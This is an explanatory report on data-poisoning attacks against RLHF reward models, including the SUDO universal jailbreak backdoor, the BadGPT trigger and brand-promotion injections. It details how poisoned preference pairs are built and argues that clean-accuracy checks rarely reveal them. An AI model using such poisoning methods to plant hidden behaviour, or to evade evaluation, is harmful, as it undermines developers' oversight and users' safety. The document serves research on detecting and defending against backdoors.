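# Clean accuracy of poisoned reward models in studies of RLHF poisoning

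## How clean accuracy is measured and what counts as a visible fall

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. These judgments come from paid workers or public datasets, and checking each one is slow and expensive, so an attacker may be able to poison the data with false ones. Researchers have tested such attacks since 2023. Many of their papers report both how well the attack worked and the poisoned model's clean accuracy, which is how well it still predicts human judgments that nobody has tampered with. Developers routinely measure clean accuracy anyway, so it matters whether poisoning changes it.

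### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example conversations. People then compare two responses to the same prompt. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response (labelled "chosen") and the other response (labelled "rejected"). In a label flip, an attacker swaps the two labels.

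Developers next train a reward model on the pairs. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to labels, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, still train their reward models with it. Let a be the score of the chosen response and b the score of the rejected one. Then

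probability that people prefer the chosen response = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

and training lowers the average, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. A flipped pair that contradicts what the reward model has learned therefore produces a large loss, and training shifts the scores towards the attacker's label. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

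In the last stage, developers train the policy, the language model that will talk to users, using the reward model in place of human judges. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtract the penalty β · log(p / p₀) from the score, where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model learned from.

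Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer shows the highest-scoring one to the user or uses it as new training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of drawing 32 responses per prompt and fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring ones. With either method, a bias in the reward model's scores can pass into the policy.

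### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified held-out preference pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. Leaderboards such as RewardBench compute the same measure on curated pairs, while RewardBench's successor offers one right answer among four, so chance is 25%. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so two reward models with the same clean accuracy can give a policy quite different incentives.

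Some attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that activates the planted behaviour. For these attacks, researchers also measure triggered accuracy, which is the reward model's accuracy after they add the trigger to every test prompt and keep the original labels. A low value means the attack worked. Below 50%, the reward model scores the rejected response higher in most pairs.

Attack success is how often the planted preference or behaviour appears, by whatever measure the study defines, so the same success rate in two papers may mean quite different things. Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attack promotes or disparages a named target such as Coca Cola, use two measures. For the reward model, they count how often a response that mentions the target in the intended tone outscores the response people had originally preferred. For the policy, they count how many of its top-ranked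 answers contain such a mention.

The poison rate, the attacker's examples as a share of the training data, needs the same care because the denominator varies. In one experiment, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 preference pairs to 349,000, a poison rate of 1%. As part of the same attack, they put 2,000 of the attacker's responses into the fine-tuning data, which held one response for each of 39,000 prompts, a rate of 5.1%.

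### Why the baseline is nowhere near 100%

Unpoisoned reward models score only about 72% to 77% in the two studies described here, so a score in this range is not in itself a sign of poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured 71.8% for an unpoisoned model on the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic, and 72.6% on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit votes. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used the harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF and measured 73.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 76.6% with a 13-billion-parameter model. They call the 7-billion result very strong for such a difficult task.

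Much of the shortfall comes from the labels. To collect HH-RLHF, the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn, the workers picked the more helpful of two responses or, when their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They used their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers did not filter workers by how well they agreed with anyone else, and they reduced each comparison to a single binary label. They later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

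Closer supervision helps, but labelers still disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) screened their labelers, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

| Data | Agreement between people | Accuracy of an unpoisoned reward model |
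|---|---|---|
| Instructions to OpenAI's models (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 72.4%; 69.6% on labelers whose judgments were not in the training data |
| News summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues for agreement; Baumgärtner and colleagues and Rando and Tramèr for accuracy) | about 63% | 71.8% to 76.6% |

In the last row, the reward models match human labels more often than the annotators match each other. Annotators' idiosyncrasies can explain most of this gap. Suppose that for every pair one response would win a vote among all annotators, and that any single annotator sides with the majority with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% implies a p of about 0.75, so a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single annotator's label about 75% of the time.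 This is higher than 63% because idiosyncrasies affect only one of the two choices being compared. If some pairs are easy and others are toss-ups, the highest accuracy a model could reach is lower, at worst equal to the agreement rate.

The 76.6% result is slightly above that upper figure, and the 63% should be treated with caution. It comes from roughly 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. It also measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, while the reward model only has to predict the crowdworkers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling of the older human test sets at 60 to 70%, but this also calls for caution, because several models in its own results average about 75% across four such sets. Those models score above 96% on RewardBench's chat pairs, most of which contain a strong response and a plainly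 weaker one. This is decent evidence that the human labels limit the models' scores on the older sets.

How much people disagree also depends on what they are judging. *RMB* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two researchers compared 200 pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and agreed on 78.0%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and to real differences in values, so not all of it is carelessness that better management could remove.

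For the study of poisoning, the upshot is that 74% is an unremarkable score. Nobody who saw it would suspect an attack.

### Two sources of noise

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy A on n independent pairs the standard error is the square root of A(1 − A)/n. Take 2,200 test pairs, about the number in Rando and Tramèr's test set, and an accuracy of 74%:

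√(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,200) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 percentage points

With the usual margin of two standard errors, a model that scores 74% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 76%. The difference between two models' accuracies is more uncertain, because each accuracy has its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so a drop from 74% to 73% is only weak evidence of a real difference.

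That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic when both models are tested on the same pairs, as they normally are, because both tend to get the hard pairs wrong. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points. Calculating that share requires pair-by-pair results, which a table of accuracies does not contain. Even with a standard error of 0.7 points, a one-point change would be less than two standard errors.

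Larger test sets give more precise estimates of accuracy. The SHP test set has 18,000 pairs, which would give a single accuracy a standard error of 0.3 points if the pairs were independent. But they cover only 2,100 prompts, and pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the real error is probably larger.

Training also adds noise. Two reward models trained on identical data with identical settings will differ, because the starting values of the new layer and the order of the examples are random. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on the same set of about 50,000 pairs and found that they gave the same response noticeably different scores. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses also varied, so the layers did not differ merely by a constant. They measured the spread of scores rather than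 accuracy, so their results can't be converted into points of accuracy. Because the ten layers shared one frozen language model, the spread probably understates how much ten separately trained models would differ.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained twelve poisoned reward models on the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, each with a different target or tone. The models' clean accuracies had a spread of 0.6 points around their average. All twelve were evaluated on the same test, so that spread comes from training and from the differences between the poisons. A study that trains only one model at each poison rate cannot separate this variation from the effect of the poison.

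### How a narrow attack disappears in an average

Suppose a share q of the test pairs touches the attacker's target, and accuracy on those pairs falls by d. If accuracy on the remaining pairs stays the same, then

fall in clean accuracy = q × d

If a backdoor's secret trigger never occurs in the test set, q is zero. This is the case for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, which responds to the word SUDO in a prompt. The formula then gives a fall of zero however large d is, so unchanged clean accuracy is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

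Suppose an attacker wants a reward model to favour one brand, and 2% of the 2,200 test pairs, or 44 of them, involve that brand. If accuracy on those 44 pairs falls from 74% to 34%, clean accuracy over the whole test set falls by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, which is less than one standard error. Scoring the 44 pairs separately would make the fall visible, since the standard error on a set that small is about 7 points, but the evaluator would need to know which brand to look for.

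The formula assumes that the other pairs are unaffected. This is not quite right when the attacker overwrites good data, but the error is small. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. If that relation carries over, losing a tenth of the pairs to an attacker would lower accuracy by roughly 0.2 points.

Random flips with no trigger or theme also do little harm to clean accuracy. If annotators would split 74 to 26 on a pair, flipping 5% of labels changes the expected split to about 72 to 28, so the majority still prefers the same response. Clean accuracy can fall most when the flips all push in one direction and target something common, such as response length, because q is then large.

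### The definition of a visible trace

In the rest of this report, poisoning leaves a visible trace if the reward model has lower clean accuracy than an unpoisoned model trained the same way, and the gap either exceeds test-set sampling error or grows with the poison rate.

The comparison model has to match the poisoned model in design because ordinary design choices change accuracy by more than most attacks could. Rando and Tramèr's two unpoisoned models differ by 3.5 points because of size alone. On a test of 2,200 pairs, a three-point fall exceeds sampling error but a one-point fall does not. A fall also counts as visible if it grows with the poison rate, which includes slow declines in which each step is too small to count alone. Four models at four rising poison rates would show strictly falling accuracy by chance only one time in 24. With two rates it would happen half the time, so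 a trend needs several rates to be good evidence.

Researchers can compare a poisoned reward model with one trained on unpoisoned data, which makes a fall in clean accuracy easier to see than it would be in practice. A developer with poisoned data usually has only one reward model, with an accuracy somewhere between 70 and 80 percent, and no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

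## Trigger words that reverse a safety reward model

The earliest attacks on reward models planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, which should leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Two studies from 2023 measured clean accuracy, and both trained an unpoisoned model for comparison.

### BadGPT and film reviews

In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a small reward model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They assume an attacker who trains and publishes the reward model, then waits for someone else to fine-tune a language model with it. Because this attacker controls the whole training process, they can use as much poisoned data as the attack needs.

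Shi and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact language model, as the reward model and 50,000 labelled IMDB film reviews as the data. The trigger was the meaningless string "cf". The poison rate was 10%, presumably of the training reviews, though the paper doesn't give the denominator. They then used the reward model to train a policy, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

| Model | Clean accuracy without the attack | Clean accuracy with the attack | Attack success |
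|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 92.72% | 92.47% | 97.23% |
| Policy | 93.76% | 92.64% | 98.37% |

Clean accuracy here appears to be the share of unmodified reviews whose sentiment the model classifies correctly. The figures are much higher than the 72% to 77% of reward models trained on human preferences because people rarely disagree about whether a film review is favourable. The paper doesn't define attack success, but in its examples the policy calls a scathing review positive when "cf" appears in the question.

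The reward model lost a quarter of a point. Shi and colleagues don't report how many reviews they tested on, but even with IMDB's full standard test set of 25,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.24 points, so the loss could be sampling error. The policy lost 1.1 points, which would be well outside sampling error on 25,000 reviews but well within it on 1,000. They report only one poison rate, so we can't tell whether either loss grows with the amount of poisoned data.

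### An annotator as the attacker

Rando and Tramèr gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker is one of the crowdworkers who supply the preference data, and wants to create a "universal jailbreak backdoor", a secret word that makes the finished policy comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr chose the word SUDO, after the Unix command that gives a user administrator rights. Without the word, the policy should refuse as usual, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

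The attacker writes a harmful request, adds SUDO at the end, receives two responses from the model and labels the more harmful one as preferred. They can't write the responses or control the last stage of training, in which the reward model scores the policy's responses. Two assumptions favour the attacker: developers reuse the prompts when they train the policy, so the prompts with SUDO appear again, and nobody checks the labels. Rando and Tramèr argue that both hold for the pipeline that produced HH-RLHF, in which the same worker wrote the prompt and compared the responses.

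Rerunning that pipeline would have cost too much, so they simulated the attacker by editing the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 training pairs. They appended SUDO to the prompt and flipped the label in a random selection of pairs, so the poisoned pairs replace honest ones instead of adding to them. The poison rate, as a share of all preference pairs, ranged from 0.5% (212 pairs) to 10% (4,253 pairs). One passage of the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, but this is a misprint, since that would be only 21 pairs.

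Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 language models. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses, including the attacker's, and then trained it on the pairs. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, once with SUDO at the end of every prompt and once without it.

| Poison rate (share of pairs) | 7B clean accuracy | 7B triggered accuracy | 13B clean accuracy | 13B triggered accuracy |
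|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

SUDO has no power of its own: it changes the unpoisoned models' accuracy by 0.3 points at most. After 212 poisoned pairs, it makes both sizes prefer the more harmful response more often than not. (The paper's introduction describes this as a fall from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two sizes.)

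Raising the poisoning rate above 5% lowers triggered accuracy only slightly, because even a perfect backdoor would not bring it close to zero. Such a backdoor would reverse every preference, so the model's mistaken preferences would become correct. A model with a clean accuracy of 74.1% would therefore have a triggered accuracy of 25.9%. The 7B model with 10% poison has a triggered accuracy of 27.2%, so its reversal is nearly complete.

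The choice of trigger made little difference when Rando and Tramèr repeated the 7B experiment with six other strings, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a jumble of symbols. Both accuracies showed similar trends.

### Whether clean accuracy fell

At 7B, all six poisoned models have higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned one, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Reversed labels seem unlikely to improve a reward model, so it is more likely that the unpoisoned model came out slightly worse than usual.

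At 13B, five of the six poisoned models score below the unpoisoned one, and the sixth, with 5% poison, scores above it. The largest drop is 1.6 points, at the lowest poison rate, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.3 points. A straight line fitted to the six poisoned models is almost flat, with a slope of less than 0.01 points per percentage point of poison.

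Clean accuracy shows no visible sign of the poisoning at either size. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the attack would be hard to detect with conventional evaluation, and their results support this.

The poison may still lower clean accuracy, since a test of this size could easily miss a fall of one point. The actual fall may well be smaller. The estimate from summarization data suggests that losing a tenth of the honest pairs lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points. Even if the two models disagreed on only a tenth of the test pairs, detecting a fall that small would take around 100,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

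The trigger helps limit the loss of clean accuracy. A flipped label on an ordinary prompt contradicts the honest labels on similar prompts, so the reward model cannot fully fit both. When every flipped pair contains SUDO, the model can avoid this conflict by learning one rule for prompts with the word and another for prompts without it.

### Attackers who choose their pairs

A real attacker might choose pairs strategically rather than at random, so Rando and Tramèr tested two such strategies on the 7B model. An "oracle" attacker uses an unpoisoned reward model to find the pairs whose responses differ most in harmfulness, and poisons those. A narrow attacker poisons only conversations on one topic, such as murder.

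| Poison rate (share of pairs) | Oracle: clean accuracy | Oracle: triggered accuracy | One topic: clean accuracy | One topic: triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 73.4% | 43.7% | 73.6% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 73.3% | 29.0% | 73.7% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 73.6% | 29.1% | 73.3% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 73.3% | 28.1% | 74.5% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 26.9% | not reported | not reported |

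Rando and Tramèr describe both attackers as comparable to the random one. That is fair at poisoning rates of 4% and above, but at lower rates the differences are larger than sampling error can explain. With 0.5% poison, random selection works best (42.5% triggered accuracy, against 49.1% and 54.4%), while at 3% it works worst, by eight or nine points. These differences are weak evidence, because each figure comes from one training run. The random attacker's results at 3% differ by almost nine points between the two model sizes, and nothing suggests that size is the reason.

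With 3% poison drawn from a single topic, triggered accuracy falls to about 30%, even though the test set covers all kinds of harmful requests. The reward model has generalized from SUDO in conversations about one topic to SUDO in conversations about others.

All 17 poisoned 7B models, including the random attacker's six, have higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned model, which scores 73.1%. Their accuracies range from 73.3% to 74.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, close to the 0.6 that Baumgärtner and colleagues found among their twelve poisoned models. If poisoning had no effect on clean accuracy, the unpoisoned model would still have a 1 in 18 chance of ranking last, so its low score could plausibly be due to chance. Training three or four unpoisoned models would have settled whether it was, and would have given a better estimate of any small loss in accuracy from poisoning.

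### What the margins add

Accuracy does not measure how strongly the reward model prefers one response, so Rando and Tramèr also plotted each test pair's margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Each dot in the plot is a test pair, with its margin without the trigger on the horizontal axis and its margin with the trigger on the vertical axis.

For an unpoisoned model, the dots rise from left to right because adding SUDO changes the margins little. Poisoning makes them slope downward instead. Where the model scores the harmless response furthest above the harmful one without SUDO, it scores the harmful one much higher with SUDO, and this pattern becomes clearer as the poison rate rises. The size of the reversal matters for the next stage of training because PPO responds to the size of the scores.

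The plots are less informative about clean behaviour. Rando and Tramèr normalized both axes, so a reader can't tell whether poisoning shrank the ordinary margins. Halving every margin would change neither clean accuracy nor the horizontal positions of the dots.

### Why the policy needs ten times more poison

A corrupted reward model does harm only if the policy learns its preferences. To test whether this happens, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO, always using 7B reward models. They generated responses to 224 test prompts, each with and without SUDO, and scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model. They removed SUDO before scoring, so any difference in score had to come from the responses.

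After one pass through the prompts, the backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at a poison rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. It did not appear at rates below 5%, although 0.5% was enough to backdoor the reward model.

Part of the explanation is that PPO can only reinforce responses the policy writes itself, so the attacker can't supply examples at this stage, and a policy that has already learned to be harmless seldom writes a harmful response. At a poison rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains SUDO, which gives the policy few chances to produce a harmful response and be rewarded for it. At 5%, one prompt in 20 contains SUDO, and the reward model's preference for harmful responses is also stronger. Rando and Tramèr suggest both of these reasons. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates a few false labels well because it has to handle so much honest disagreement among annotators.

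Raising the poison rate increases both the number of triggered prompts and the strength of the reward model's bias, so the main experiment can't separate their effects. A further test at 3% partly separates them. With a second epoch of PPO, the backdoor now worked, but less well than at 5% with one epoch. This was despite more exposures to triggered prompts during training, about 2,550 against 2,130 if each epoch covers the whole training set. The number of exposures therefore can't fully explain how well the backdoor works. Another plausible factor is the weaker bias of the 3% reward model, which had a triggered accuracy of 38.2% rather than 28.2%.

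At a 3% poisoning rate, poisoning only conversations about murder also produced a backdoor that worked well on that topic, but it spread only a little to others. The backdoor therefore generalized less in the policy than in the reward model, which had reversed its preferences across the whole test set. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference at this rate.

The 5% threshold is specific to this set-up. The responses in HH-RLHF came from models other than the ones under attack, and an attacker who could choose prompts to suit the target might need to poison less of the data. Rando and Tramèr consider poisoning 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs, likely impractical for a real attacker.

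A developer watching only clean accuracy would not notice the poisoning, even at the 5% poison rate where the policy becomes dangerous. At that rate, the two poisoned reward models score 74.4% and 77.0%, both higher than their unpoisoned counterparts. Raising the poison rate also barely changed the average score of the policies' responses to prompts without SUDO.

The printed samples suggest a change that an average score could miss. For three prompts without the trigger, both policies with 10% poison answered with only an ellipsis, while policies with less poison mostly gave short refusals. If those dots are literal output, a person reading the responses would have noticed the difference. But three prompts are very few, and the unpoisoned policies were not articulate either, answering "Sorry, what?" several times.

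### Backdoored models for others to study

Rando and Tramèr published many of their models, and other researchers have since used them. The models are available from the account of their ETH Zurich laboratory, ethz-spylab. They include reward models, such as *poisoned-reward-7b-SUDO-10*, with 10% poison, and policies, such as *poisoned-rlhf-7b-SUDO-04*, with 4%, just below the threshold.

For a competition in 2024, the laboratory went much further, with five new 7B policies that each had a different trigger and a poison rate of 25%. It invited teams to find the triggers (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The main text gives no clean accuracy for the poisoned reward models, which would have been a valuable addition to the accuracy tables because poisoning had removed a quarter of the honest pairs. It instead reports the average score that an unpoisoned reward model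 gave to the policies' responses. On the validation prompts, this was between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the correct one.

The two best teams searched for the triggers by comparing the five policies' embeddings, the lists of numbers each policy stores for every word fragment it knows. Training on a trigger had moved the embeddings of its fragments unusually far. One team recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The method requires similar models with different triggers, which Rando and colleagues point out a developer is unlikely to have. A developer is also unlikely to have a matching unpoisoned model for comparing clean accuracy.

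*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) examines how easily small changes to the text reverse a reward model's preferences. It retests the released reward model with 10% poison. On 2,312 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, the model had a clean accuracy of 73.9%, almost the same as the 74.1% that Rando and Tramèr had measured. The researchers then added SUDO to the prompts of the about 1,709 pairs that the model had ranked correctly. The preference reversed in 1,580 of them, or 92.5%.

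That percentage excludes the pairs the model had got wrong without the trigger. If the earlier triggered accuracy of 27.2% also holds on this test set, the trigger must have corrected about 500 of those 603 pairs, or 83%. The backdoor would then reverse wrong preferences nearly as reliably as correct ones.

Other manipulations of the same model were far weaker. Rewording the responses without changing their meaning reversed 30.7% of the correct preferences. Appending a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 26.6%.

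The study also tested three reward models with no known poisoning, two from the company Skywork and one called Beaver. Their results show that clean accuracy can be a misleading basis for choosing between models.

| Reward model | Clean accuracy on HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr's 7B model, 10% poison | 73.9% | 41.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 87.0% |
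| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 83.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 27.8% |

The poisoned model scores ten points higher on the harmlessness pairs. The comparison favors it because it was trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, but a developer who chose a model by this column would pick the backdoored one.

The leaderboard score is also a poor warning of poisoning. The poisoned model scores 41.8%, far behind the Skywork models, but its age and narrow training on harmlessness judgments could explain the gap. Its scores of 71.8% on safety and only 19.1% on mathematics fit this explanation, and Beaver scores lower overall without any known poison. Nobody ran RewardBench 2 on the model's unpoisoned counterpart, so it is unknown how much of the gap, if any, is due to poison.

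The trigger also works on questions unrelated to safety. The researchers paired reference answers with poor answers from language models to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The poisoned model preferred the reference answer in 63.6% of pairs, and SUDO reversed 96.9% of those preferences. The reversal is clear, but the 63.6% is hard to interpret because the two Skywork models scored 28.4% on the same kind of test, far worse than guessing. Something other than truthfulness, perhaps length or style, seems to drive the scores.

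The trigger leaves a trace in the model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, here 16,384. A classifier using the raw activity distinguished triggered pairs from ordinary ones only 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 92.7% using the autoencoder's features. Suppressing 200 of the features restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences in held-out pairs, and the model kept 95.6% of its correct judgments on ordinary pairs.

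Both results depend on knowing the trigger. The researchers trained the classifier on examples with SUDO and picked the 200 features by comparing responses with and without it. They tested their methods on unfamiliar paraphrases and unfamiliar appended phrases, using one of the Skywork models, but didn't test them on a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A developer who already knew the word could search the preference data for it and delete the poisoned pairs.

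## Reward models taught to favour a brand or cause

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack that needs no secret trigger. After poisoning, the policy is meant to mention a chosen target in its responses to ordinary prompts, in a favourable or hostile tone. A trigger would be no use to an advertiser, for example, who wants the model to bring up a product whatever people ask. This attack looks harder to hide than a backdoor, because the planted preference stays active when a developer measures clean accuracy.

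The six targets were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Pairing each target with two tones and two datasets (SHP and the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF) gave 24 combinations. Each combination had its own reward model, built on Google's FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters), and its own policy, built on FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters).

### Three kinds of injected pair

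The attacker can add pairs to a public dataset but can't alter the existing ones or influence the training. Baumgärtner and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 rewrite the response people had preferred so that it mentioned the target in the intended tone. They discarded rewrites more than 1.5 times as long as the original. In one example, advice about wrinkles is unchanged until near the end, where it praises Coca Cola for preventing thirst. Such a rewrite is called a "planted response" below.

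The attacker combines these rewrites with existing responses in three ways.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What the pair teaches | Pairs added to HH-RLHF | Pairs added to SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted response | The response people had rejected | Mentioning the target is good | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted response | A rewrite with the opposite tone | The tone has to be right | 500 | 750 |
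| The response people had rejected | A rewrite with the opposite tone | A mention in the wrong tone is worse than none | 500 | 750 |

Pairs of the first kind rank an edited copy of the response people preferred above the one they rejected, which hardly conflicts with the honest data. Pairs of the third kind do conflict with it, since they rank a rejected response above an edited copy of the preferred one. But the edit marks these pairs, much as SUDO marked the flipped ones, so the reward model can learn to penalize the unwanted mention without unlearning anything else.

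The 2,000 pairs added to HH-RLHF are 4.6% of the original 43,835, or 4.4% of the enlarged set. The poison also enters the first stage of training, because developers fine-tune the policy on preferred responses. At that stage it makes up 2.3% of the HH-RLHF prompts. On SHP, the poison makes up 1% of the preference pairs but 5.1% of the fine-tuning data, because each prompt has about nine pairs on average but contributes only one response to fine-tuning.

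### Clean accuracy with and without the poison

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs that compare a planted response with the response people originally preferred. None of the injected pairs make this comparison, and it is the hardest for the attacker because the reward model has learned to score both responses highly.

| Data | Reward model | Clean accuracy | Planted response beats the originally preferred one |
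|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Unpoisoned | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Poisoned, average of 12 | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| SHP | Unpoisoned | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| SHP | Poisoned, average of 12 | 72.7% | 89.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed about the same. Individual models score from 71.0% to 72.8% on HH-RLHF and from 71.6% to 73.0% on SHP, and 16 of the 24 score above their unpoisoned counterpart. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that a developer would struggle to detect the attack from the reward model's evaluation scores.

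Averaging over twelve poisoned models removes most of the training noise, so this is better evidence than a single poisoned model could give. The weakness is again that each dataset has only one unpoisoned model for comparison. If unpoisoned models vary from run to run as much as the poisoned ones do, an average fall in clean accuracy of more than about 1.2 points on HH-RLHF, or 0.8 points on SHP, is unlikely, though smaller falls are possible.

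The SHP model with the negative Planned Parenthood poison stands out. It scores 71.6%, one point below the unpoisoned model, while the other eleven all score at least 72.4%. With 18,409 test pairs, a one-point gap is at the edge of sampling error. But this model also learned the attacker's preference less well than any other SHP model, at 80.4%. If learning the poison displaced correct judgments, one would expect low accuracy to come with a strong planted preference. A slightly poor training run would explain both figures.

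In the last column of the table, the two poisoned averages are almost the same, but the poison added 66 points on HH-RLHF and only 25 on SHP. On SHP, the unpoisoned model already preferred the planted responses about two times in three. Baumgärtner and colleagues don't explain this preference. Perhaps PaLM 2's rewrites read better than the Reddit comments they replace.

Length is another possible confounder. On HH-RLHF the planted responses tend to be longer, and a rule of always picking the longer response would choose them 76.8% of the time. For negative mentions the rule would score 75.0%, not far below the poisoned models' 80.4%. To check whether the models had learned the target's name, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced it with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The preference for planted responses fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4%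 on SHP, so the name affects the preference and length alone can't explain it.

The same test suggests that much of the effect spills over to rivals. The HH-RLHF model poisoned to favour Coca Cola preferred the planted response 97.0% of the time, and 86.4% of the time when the drink was Pepsi. It is uncertain how much of this spillover the poisoning caused, because there are no results for an unpoisoned model on the swapped names.

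### Less poison, different poison and a smaller model

Even a slight drop in clean accuracy from poisoning might show up in the variations that Baumgärtner and colleagues tried. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of target and tone, with the spread between models after the ± sign.

| Variation | Data | Poison rate (share of pairs) | Clean accuracy | Planted response beats the originally preferred one |
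|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer pairs of each kind | HH-RLHF | 2.3% | 71.9% ± 0.3 | 86.2% |
| Fewer pairs of each kind | SHP | 0.6% | 72.8% ± 0.3 | 78.7% |
| No opposite-tone pairs | HH-RLHF | 2.3% | 71.1% ± 2.3 | 99.6% |
| No opposite-tone pairs | SHP | 0.6% | 72.8% ± 0.2 | 98.1% |
| Smaller reward model | HH-RLHF | 4.6% | 70.5% ± 0.4 | 73.6% |
| Smaller reward model | SHP | 1.0% | 72.2% ± 0.2 | 90.2% |

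Clean accuracy barely changes with the amount of poison. On HH-RLHF, it is 71.8% with no poison, 71.9% at a poison rate of 2.3%, and 71.8% at 4.6%. On SHP, it is 72.6% with no poison, 72.8% at 0.6%, and 72.7% at 1.0%.

Much cruder poisoning would also have been hard to detect at these rates. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels of randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs and found that a 10% swap rate lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Those swaps made correct labels wrong, whereas the injected pairs leave all the original labels unchanged.

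Without the opposite-tone pairs, nothing in the data teaches the reward model that a mention can be bad, so it prefers planted responses even more often, almost without exception. But the attacker loses control over tone, because in over 99% of HH-RLHF pairs and 98% of SHP pairs, these models also prefer a mention in the wrong tone to the response people had liked.

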